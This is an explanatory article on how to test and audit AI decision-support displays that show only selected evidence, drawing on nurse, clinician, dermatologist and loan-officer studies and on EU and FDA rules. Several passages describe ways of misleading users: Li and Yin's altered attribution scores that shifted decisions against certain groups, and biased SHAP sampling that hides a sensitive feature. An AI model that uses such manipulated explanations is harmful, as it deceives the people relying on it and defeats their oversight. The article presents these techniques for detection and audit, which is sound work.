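| Advice with random evidence | The answer and three items drawn at random | Whether the choice of items matters, compared with selected evidence |
| Advice with the full record | The answer and every item | What omission costs or saves, compared with selected evidence |

The researchers randomly assign nurses to five conditions, all of which use the same patients. In the first four, nurses can press a button to open the full record, as they might on the ward, and the software logs who does. Nurses should not see the record before giving their first answer, because they would then already know what the display later leaves out.

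Researchers often skip the control condition, in which nurses see randomly chosen evidence. Three rows of figures under a recommendation may make it look well supported whatever the rows contain. If nurses follow the advice as often with random items as with selected ones, and their decisions are no worse, the ranking method is adding nothing. The random display needs the same layout, baselines and number of rows as the selected one, with items redrawn for each nurse so that the result does not depend on one lucky set.

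An extra group that sees the summary and the advice together would show how much giving a first answer changes behaviour. The study also needs correct answers that do not come from the system, such as the judgments of specialists who read the whole record without seeing the system's advice.

### Cases in which the omitted evidence decides

For some of the 40 patients, the display must omit evidence that would reverse the conclusion. The earlier patient with four findings is one example, because the two findings in favour of sepsis put its probability at 75%, but all four put it at 20%. To find such cases, researchers can ask some specialists to judge each patient from the displayed items and others to judge from the full record. A case qualifies if the two groups reach opposite decisions and the full record leads to the right one. The omitted evidence should include facts that the model used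 but the display left out, like the loan applicant's income, and facts that the model never had, like the lung patient's diagnosis.

A study can detect harm from omission only if it includes cases where the hidden items change the right answer. Otherwise, a nurse who ignores those items does no worse, and the short display will look as good as the full one, or better because it is quicker to read.

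Here is an invented result:

| Correct decisions | Selected evidence | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 90% | 84% |
| Cases that the omitted evidence reverses | 30% | 70% |

A study with only ordinary cases would show selection improving accuracy by 6 percentage points. On the other cases, selection lowers accuracy by 40 points. The two effects cancel out if about 13% of patients are of the second type, so the better display depends on how common such patients are on the ward. The researchers should report results for the two types separately and then weight them by each type's real frequency.

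A random sample of patients may include too few for whom the omitted evidence reverses the conclusion. If one patient in 50 is such a case, a random set of 30 has a 55% chance of including none. Researchers therefore have to add these cases deliberately, but if they add too many, participants may become more suspicious of the display than they would be at work.

Including wrong advice in the test is just as necessary. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot in which the advice was always correct, and lists this as a limitation. Participants in such a study never receive wrong advice, so a display that makes them accept everything would get the best result.

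### Measuring reliance

Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

- Accuracy = correct final answers ÷ all answers
- Over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice
- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

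Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two relative measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the measures' definitions term by term. Both exclude cases where the person and the system agree from the start, because agreement does not show whether the advice had any effect.

Suppose people judge 100 cases with advice alone and 100 equivalent cases with selected evidence as well:

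| First answer | Advice | Cases | Correct at the end, advice alone | Correct at the end, selected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **72** | **75** |

The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Advice alone | Selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
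| Accuracy | 72% | 75% |
| Over-reliance | 19/25 = 76% | 22/25 = 88% |
| Under-reliance | 9/75 = 12% | 3/75 = 4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 21/30 = 70% | 27/30 = 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6/15 = 40% | 3/15 = 20% |

The evidence raised accuracy by three cases, but it did not help people tell right advice from wrong. It made them 20 percentage points more likely to switch to either kind. For wrong advice, the switching rate rose from 60% to 80%, so the share of wrong advice that people resisted halved, from 40% to 20%. Accuracy improved only because people had 30 chances to switch to right advice and 15 to switch to wrong advice. With 15 of each, it would not have changed.

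Whether the display is an improvement also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The display prevents six rejections of right advice but causes three acceptances of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, people are better off without the evidence. The fall from 6 refusals of wrong advice to 3 could easily be due to chance, so a real study needs many more cases where the advice is wrong.

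In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, showing past cases likewise raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, describes a study in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. It treats appropriate reliance as two numbers so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in the other.

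An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that users have become better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice drawn from more than one type of data, in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

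Two other common measures are even less informative, because neither depends on whether the system's advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the system's, and the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. In the example with 100 cases, agreement rises from 85% to 94% and switching from 67% to 87%. A developer could present both increases as signs of success.

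Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten measured over-reliance and under-reliance from final answers, ten used the relative measures, and two tracked whether technology dominated the user's decision. These approaches can classify the same behaviour differently. In the example, the ten cases where the person's first answer and the advice were both wrong count towards over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing, but not towards relative self-reliance. Researchers should therefore publish the number of cases for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

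### Trust ratings and proxy tasks

Asking people whether they trust a display is easier than testing their decisions. Another shortcut is a proxy task, in which people usually use the explanation to guess the system's answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both shortcuts with performance on an actual decision.

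Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and explained its judgment with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed what the system would decide. In the actual task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the system's advice with explanations.

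| Result | Proxy task | Actual task |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system with similar meals (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust in the system with ingredients (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| System that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct when the system erred, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the system erred, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have concluded that people trusted the similar meals more and performed equally well with both. Trust ratings from the actual task would have led the designer to choose the ingredients, but people who saw ingredients were much worse at resisting the system's errors. The pictures could make an error visible, as when the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce and showed similar-looking meals. Repeating both experiments gave the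 same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that proxy tasks force people to pay attention to the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it. In a smaller study that supports this, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. Talking about an explanation may therefore make people use it more carefully than they would in silence. Interviews and think-aloud sessions help show why a display confuses people, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it will mislead them.

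Trust predicts behaviour to some extent. In the fact-checking experiment that Sun reprints, people who said they relied more on the system also followed its verdicts more often (r = 0.425). But that correlation accounts for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system, and people who follow more verdicts do not necessarily make better decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included ratings of trust, confidence or similar impressions. Such ratings can help explain a result, but researchers still need to count right and wrong decisions.

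### How long people look at the evidence

Researchers who test a display assume that participants look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made that assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found it was wrong. Their 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would finish a degree or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the system's suggestion and gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw which facts about the student mattered most, through highlighting, a bar chart or text. The suggestions were right for 11 of the 15 students.

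In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. As a check, some explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the system's suggestion. Of the participants who were shown this instruction, 87% failed the check.

The 87% who failed the check may still have read some of the explanations. The check appeared on the easiest case, where everyone's first answer already matched the suggestion, and the researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. Some people may also have read the odd instruction and chosen the sensible answer anyway. Participants took the rest of the task seriously enough to improve from 65.5% to 72.3% correct after seeing the suggestions.

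People spent about half as long on their final answer when the system agreed with them. This is a problem for any display that relies on people reading counter-evidence. If a nurse and a model both wrongly treat a low oxygen saturation as a sign of deterioration, the nurse has little reason to read further, even though the correct diagnosis may be on the screen. A study should therefore include cases where people and the system tend to make the same mistake, and should record which items people open.

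In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants took four times as long with text explanations as with no explanation, but longer reading did not ensure better judgment. Text also made them more likely to switch to the AI's suggestion. Among those without experience of AI who read text explanations, 76.7% switched when the suggestion was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Across all groups, participants switched in 48% of cases when the suggestion was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer in 66% of cases when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). The researchers had designed the study to answer other questions and analysed attention only after seeing the data, so these patterns need confirmation.

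### A trial with 457 clinicians

Regulators have suggested that explanations could help clinicians notice faults in a model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

Each clinician could work through nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with each description giving symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they judged the first two patients without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

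The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. A biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The researchers expected clinicians to see from this that the model was behaving incorrectly.

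Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline:

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine judgments with the biased model (three diseases for each of three patients), so a fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The loss was mainly in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more diseases that the patients did not have.

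The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the difference was not significant. Its published interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so heatmaps could have slightly increased the harm or recovered more than half of the loss. The result is better read as no clear evidence of a benefit, although Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model may also be due to chance.

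This trial is a good model for other studies because it used clinicians, measured their accuracy without AI, and showed every participant both good and bad advice. The bad advice came with a visible clue, so the trial tested whether participants noticed a fault rather than whether they liked the explanation. A study using only the standard model would have found a gain from AI and a slightly larger gain with heatmaps.

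The trial did not test omission, because clinicians had the same patient information with and without heatmaps. A condition with random heatmaps would have shown whether the highlighted areas mattered. The trial was also a web survey, without the interruptions of a ward or the chance to examine a patient.

### Volunteers and experts

Most research on reliance uses people with no professional knowledge of the task. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments did so, and about half of the papers acknowledged it as a limitation. Two recent studies of clinicians show how much the results can differ.

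Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience. The table compares them with participants in two of the other experiments:

| Participants | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
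|---|---|---|
| Online participants predicting student outcomes | 48% | 66% |
| People identifying birds, suggestion only | 41% | 89% |
| Dermatologists | 10% | 86% |

The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. When the advice differed from their own answer, they switched to it in 139 of the 1,384 cases where it was right and 82 of the 569 where it was wrong. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of 5,352, consistent with the reported improvement of about 1%. Following the advice in every disagreement would have gained them 815 correct answers, or about 15 percentage points. Under-reliance was the larger problem for these dermatologists, and a display designed only to make them more sceptical would have helped little.

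Clinicians in another study accepted far more wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 invented cases each, 11 of them with wrong AI recommendations. The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), although they rated these about 0.8 points lower than right ones on a 7-point trust scale. They rejected 112 of 680 right recommendations (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be slightly higher.

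The pilot's participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their professional credentials. Participants did not answer the cases before seeing the advice, so nobody can tell how many would have made the same mistakes without it. Nurses in particular do not normally make all the diagnoses and treatment decisions that the cases required, so the contrast with the dermatologists may reflect familiarity with the task as much as profession.

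Evidence on whether explanations help clinicians is also limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The small gain from adding heatmaps was not significant, and it could be the result of practice because the neurosurgeons completed the conditions in sequence.

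The stroke experiment with counterfactual explanations allows a rare direct comparison between therapists and untrained people, who used the same displays. The counterfactuals made the untrained participants better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but only made the therapists more sceptical of both. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that a display that helps volunteers judge outputs will also help experts.

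Tests with volunteers are useful for comparing layouts and finding out whether people open a link or overlook a warning, but they cannot show how often nurses will follow an alert. Volunteers are also poor substitutes for nurses in tests of whether people notice missing information, because noticing it requires knowing what should be there. A volunteer has no reason to ask whether an oxygen saturation of 90% is normal for a patient. An experienced nurse might ask at once, or might be too busy to. Before a hospital adopts a display, the staff who will use it should therefore test it on records from their own wards, including those of patients for whom the missing fact changes the decision.

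## Finding and preventing distorted selection

A test with staff covers only the version of the display they used. The supplier may later change the model, the baseline or the number of rows, and no hospital or bank can run a new trial after every update. Reviewers therefore also need checks they can run on the software alone. When a check finds a lopsided selection, they need to know the cause, because a bug and a deliberate choice need different fixes.

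### Error, commercial interest and intent to steer

Suppose a lender's screen shows three factors for each applicant, and they almost never favour the applicant. A programmer may have mistakenly sorted the factors from those that raise the risk most to those that lower it most, so that only factors that raise the risk reach the top. Sorting by the size of each factor's effect, whether it raises or lowers the risk, fixes the error.

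Commercial incentives can also lead to a screen that shows one-sided evidence, even if the software has no bug and nobody wants loans to be wrongly refused. If banks judge the software by how often loan officers follow its advice, the supplier has a reason to keep whichever layout gets the most agreement, and that may be the one-sided one. A corrected screen will probably become one-sided again unless the bank changes what it rewards, for example by scoring the supplier on test cases that include wrong advice.

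Someone may also distort the selection on purpose to steer decisions, perhaps to refuse more people from a district that the lender wants to leave without saying so. Correcting the screen is then not enough, because the same person could distort the next version. The lender also has to give someone else control of the selection rule.

A reviewer can measure the distortion, but needs contracts, messages and records of changes to find its cause. If the distortion consistently benefits whoever chose the selection rule, the reviewer has good reason to ask for these records, although an error can also benefit someone by accident.

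Evidence from real use is scarce, and one documented case involves alerts in medical records software, not AI. In 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, which supplied the software, would pay $145 million. The company admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer in return for using its software to influence prescribing. According to the department, drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the conditions for showing them and in some cases written the text. The case shows that money can shape the evidence doctors see, but not how often this happens. Nobody seems to have measured how common distorted selection is in AI displays. Measuring it would require records of what the displays left out.

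### An experiment with altered scores

Most of the evidence on deliberate steering comes from online experiments. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether someone who controls the explanation, but not the prediction, can change what people decide. They first collected decisions from 272 people to learn how people respond to predictions and attributions, which are scores for each feature or word. They then gave 913 people 15 cases each, with the AI's prediction and attributions. Of these people, 603 saw scores from SHAP or LIME, two common attribution methods, and 310 saw scores that the researchers had altered to push decisions in opposite directions for two groups.

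| Task | Accuracy of the AI | Direction of the push | Gap between groups that widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 76% | Yes for men, no for women | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | Yes for Black defendants, no for white defendants | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if it leans Republican | False negatives (p < 0.01) |
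| Is this text toxic? | 86% | Yes if its target is white, no if its target is Black | False positives (p < 0.1) |

A false positive in the second task is a defendant whom a participant expected to reoffend but who did not. Decisions are less fair by this measure if participants make this mistake more often about Black defendants than about white ones. The altered scores made decisions significantly less fair on one measure in three of the four tasks. The toxicity result deserves little weight because, with two measures and four tasks, chance alone would produce about one result at that level.

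Participants also rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness and four other qualities, and the ratings of altered and ordinary scores did not differ significantly. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since each person saw only one kind of explanation and nobody asked them to look for anything wrong. But users of a real system are in the same position, so a lender could not count on its officers' complaints to reveal altered scores.

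These scores were false rather than selected from the model's true attributions, and their sum only had to point towards the AI's recommendation. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about displays that show true figures and omit others. A designer limited to true figures has less freedom, but still a good deal. In the earlier lending example, where eight contributions add up to +0.5, a designer could choose three that add up to +2.1 or three that add up to −1.1. Two other experiments suggest that selection can be enough to influence people. When an algorithm chose which of GPT-4's notes to show, people's decisions changed although the wording of each note stayed the same. Li and Yin also describe work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who edited explanations by hand, for example to hide sensitive features, and found that this could mislead people into trusting a model.

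Li and Yin then used the same approach to help people. They designed scores that pushed another 276 participants towards an answer combining the AI's prediction with a forecast of what people would decide alone. Compared with SHAP and LIME, these scores significantly improved accuracy on the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. They made no significant difference on the toxic-text task, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

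A designer could take this as a case for well-meant steering, since decisions improved and users rated the explanations no lower. But scores chosen for their effect on users no longer reflect what drove the prediction, so they could mislead an officer looking for a fault in the model. A system could instead recommend the combined answer openly.

### Checking one loan application

In an invented example, a model gives a loan applicant 56 risk points, and a loan officer has to review anyone above 50. The officer's screen shows the three factors with the largest attributions, calculated against the average score of all applicants, which is 40. A reviewer with access to the model calculates the attributions for every factor, then repeats the calculation against applicants who narrowly passed, whose average score is 48.

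| Factor | Against all applicants | Against those who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income over the past year | +12 (shown) | +5 |
| Size of the loan | +9 (shown) | +8 |
| Overdrafts | +7 (shown) | +6 |
| Payment history | −6 | −5 |
| Savings | −5 | −7 |
| Time in current job | −4 | −1 |
| Other debts | +3 | +2 |
| **Total** | **+16** | **+8** |

**Recomputing with another defensible baseline** can change which factors the officer sees. With the second baseline, the top three are loan size, savings and overdrafts. Income falls from first place to joint fourth, and a point in the applicant's favour appears on the screen. The three visible factors would add up to +7, close to the true total of +8. On the officer's current screen, they add up to +28, while the true total is +16.

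This comparison cannot show which baseline is right, and it misses any fault that both share, such as a poor choice of reference cases. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a biased reference sample can hide the role of a sensitive feature such as gender. Reviewers should therefore draw the sample themselves from the lender's complete data.

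If the software estimates attributions by random sampling, the reviewer can repeat the ranking 20 times to see whether the top factors change. Income and loan size might reach the top three every time, overdrafts in 13 runs and payment history in the other 7. Whether the officer sees anything in the applicant's favour then depends on chance, and the display should show both overdrafts and payment history or neither. Repetition does not reveal a mistake that recurs in every run, such as the faulty sort. It also reveals nothing if the supplier has fixed the random seed, so the reviewer must be able to change the seed.

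**Reviewers should measure coverage separately in each direction.** The three visible factors account for 28 of the 46 points of absolute attribution against all applicants, or 61%. That total hides an imbalance, because the screen covers 28 of the 31 points that raise the risk (90%) and none of the 15 that lower it. A large gap across many applicants would point to the sort or the selection rule as the cause. Coverage counts only what the model used, so a display could reach 100% in both directions and still omit the most important fact in the file.

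One check is to list the strongest counter-evidence that the interface omitted. Among the model's own factors, this is payment history, followed by savings and time in the current job. An officer who assumed the visible factors were the only ones would place the applicant at 68 points instead of 56. The omitted factors do not bring her below 50, but they make her case borderline rather than a clear refusal.

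The reviewer then reads the whole file and finds a letter from her employer. She spent half of the past year on parental leave and is now back on full pay. With her current salary in place of last year's income, the model gives her 45 points, so she would not have needed a review. The letter is the strongest counter-evidence, but it has no row in the table because the model never received it.

The letter was not among the model's inputs, so no calculation on them would have found it. Someone has to read a sample of complete files, preferably before seeing what the screen showed, so that it doesn't influence which facts they consider important. Reading thirty files a month might be enough to find a common omission, but would probably miss a rare one. Readers can also disagree about which facts matter, and they cannot find a fact that nobody put in the file.

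**Comparing selections across groups can reveal distortion.** Because of the letter, the reviewer checks other applicants who took parental leave. Among all flagged applicants whose payment history lowered their score by at least 5 points, she counts how often the screen showed that history. It appeared for 80 of the 200 who had taken no leave (40%), but only 8 of the 50 who had (16%). The same rule applies to everyone, but leave reduces the past year's income, and low income takes one of the three rows, which pushes a good payment history off the screen.

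This check works only for groups that the reviewer can identify. Lenders often do not record who has taken leave, and the law may restrict what they can record about race or health. The check is also less reliable for small groups. With ten people in the leave group, the same rates would mean a difference of two or three people, which could easily be chance. Equal rates would not show that the screen is fair, because it could be equally misleading about both groups.

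**Keep a log of what the display showed and withheld.** The other checks need to know what was on the screen at the time of the decision, and rerunning the software a year later may not reproduce it. For each case, the log should record:

- the version of the model and the values it received
- every attribution, including those the screen left out
- the baseline, the selection rule and the random seed
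- the text and figures that appeared, in order
- what the officer opened, and what the officer decided

In this case, the log might show that the officer refused the loan after 40 seconds without opening the full list. The log and a record of changes might together show that the supplier had switched to the all-applicant baseline a month earlier because officers followed the advice more often with it. That would suggest commercial interest rather than a bug. Lenders can make such changes harder to hide by requiring a written reason and a second person's approval for each one, and by repeating the checks afterwards.

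The log cannot contain the letter because the software never read it. It records that a row appeared but not whether the officer read it. It can also mislead a reviewer if the person who distorted the display controls the log, so someone independent should receive a copy of each entry as it is made. On a ward, the log should include a sample of patients for whom no alert appeared, because not showing an alert is also a selection.

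The logs need little storage. The larger Brisbane hospital has about 410 alerts a day, so logging forty values for each would produce about 16,400 numbers daily. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the log duplicates medical or financial records and tracks how individual staff work.

A log can also help someone who wants to steer decisions. Li and Yin needed 630 to 1,200 decisions per task to learn how people respond to explanations. At 410 alerts a day, a hospital would collect that many in about three days. Li and Yin call for organisations to secure such data. A hospital could let reviewers search the log but require approval before anyone, including the supplier, uses it to redesign the display.

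If a supplier refuses access to the model, a bank can still read files, count how often each factor appears for different groups and keep copies of the screen, but it cannot calculate what the screen left out. The bank should therefore secure access in the purchase contract, before the supplier has a reason to refuse.

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, software that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits,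 interpret its output correctly, override that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article applies to the invented lender yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex gives these dates:

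| Type of high-risk system | Example | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the act lists in Annex III | Credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | Many AI medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that installs its software in 2026 and leaves the design alone could therefore use it for years without either article applying.

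Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III has a significant adverse effect on them. The organisation that made the decision must, on request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

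Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date, because the amendments did not postpone it. However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and older systems have the exemption described above. It is therefore doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 today.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived, so the ban could cover a screen built to turn loan officers against certain applicants. It would be much harder to apply to a sorting error, or to a layout that a supplier kept because customers liked it.

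### Explaining automated credit decisions

EU data protection law separately entitles applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

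Such an explanation can be true and still leave out important facts. The invented applicant might learn that she would have passed if she had asked for a smaller loan, but not that her payment history counted in her favour or that nobody considered her employer's letter. The court's requirement that the explanation reflect the procedure actually used would rule out invented scores like those in Li and Yin's experiment, but would still allow a short selection of true ones.

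The right also requires that the decision be based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the court held in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant whose loan officer follows the score almost automatically therefore has a good claim. If the officer genuinely weighs the whole file, the right may not apply, even though a misleading screen could still have influenced the officer.

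### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, clinical decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January 2026. The fourth criterion is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA can regulate software that fails any criterion as a device, but failing one does not make the software illegal.

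The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and giving the relevant facts about the patient. The output should also mention unknowns, such as missing or corrupted values. According to the full document, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), developers should avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available "as appropriate".

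In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, partly because it does not adequately disclose its inputs or the key variables that influenced its recommendation. Another program, which lists treatments for kidney failure, meets the criterion. It shows how the patient's details match the guidelines and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

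That last safeguard would not have helped the patient with chronic lung disease. Her diagnosis was in the record but was not one of the model's expected inputs, so the software would not have reported it as missing. A more useful passage in the guidance gives a recommendation based on "inputs that do not omit material information" as an example of one that clinicians can evaluate. Her diagnosis is surely material, but this passage concerns what goes into a recommendation, and a program could use the diagnosis without displaying it.

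The ward alert would fail the fourth criterion anyway. The FDA considers that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff to signs of deterioration. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not made clear which other decisions count as time-critical. The guidance does not set out the requirements for device software, so its advice on reviewing evidence does not apply to the alerts that staff have least time to check.

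### What these rules leave open

None of these provisions expressly requires a display to state how much evidence it left out or to show the strongest evidence against its recommendation. The AI Act calls for the main elements of a decision, the Court of Justice requires a concise explanation, and the FDA warns about overload. All three leave room for selecting evidence, but none sets a test for whether the selection is lopsided. Even Regulation B, which forbids US lenders to leave out a principal reason for a refusal, is meant to tell applicants what counted against them and does not ensure that loan officers see what counted in an applicant's favour.

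They also do not expressly require a record of the evidence that a user saw. Article 12 of the AI Act, which has been postponed to the same dates as Articles 13 and 14, will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. A regulator could interpret this as covering what the screen showed, but the article does not mention it. A bank or hospital that wants the log to include omitted evidence will have to ask its supplier for it.
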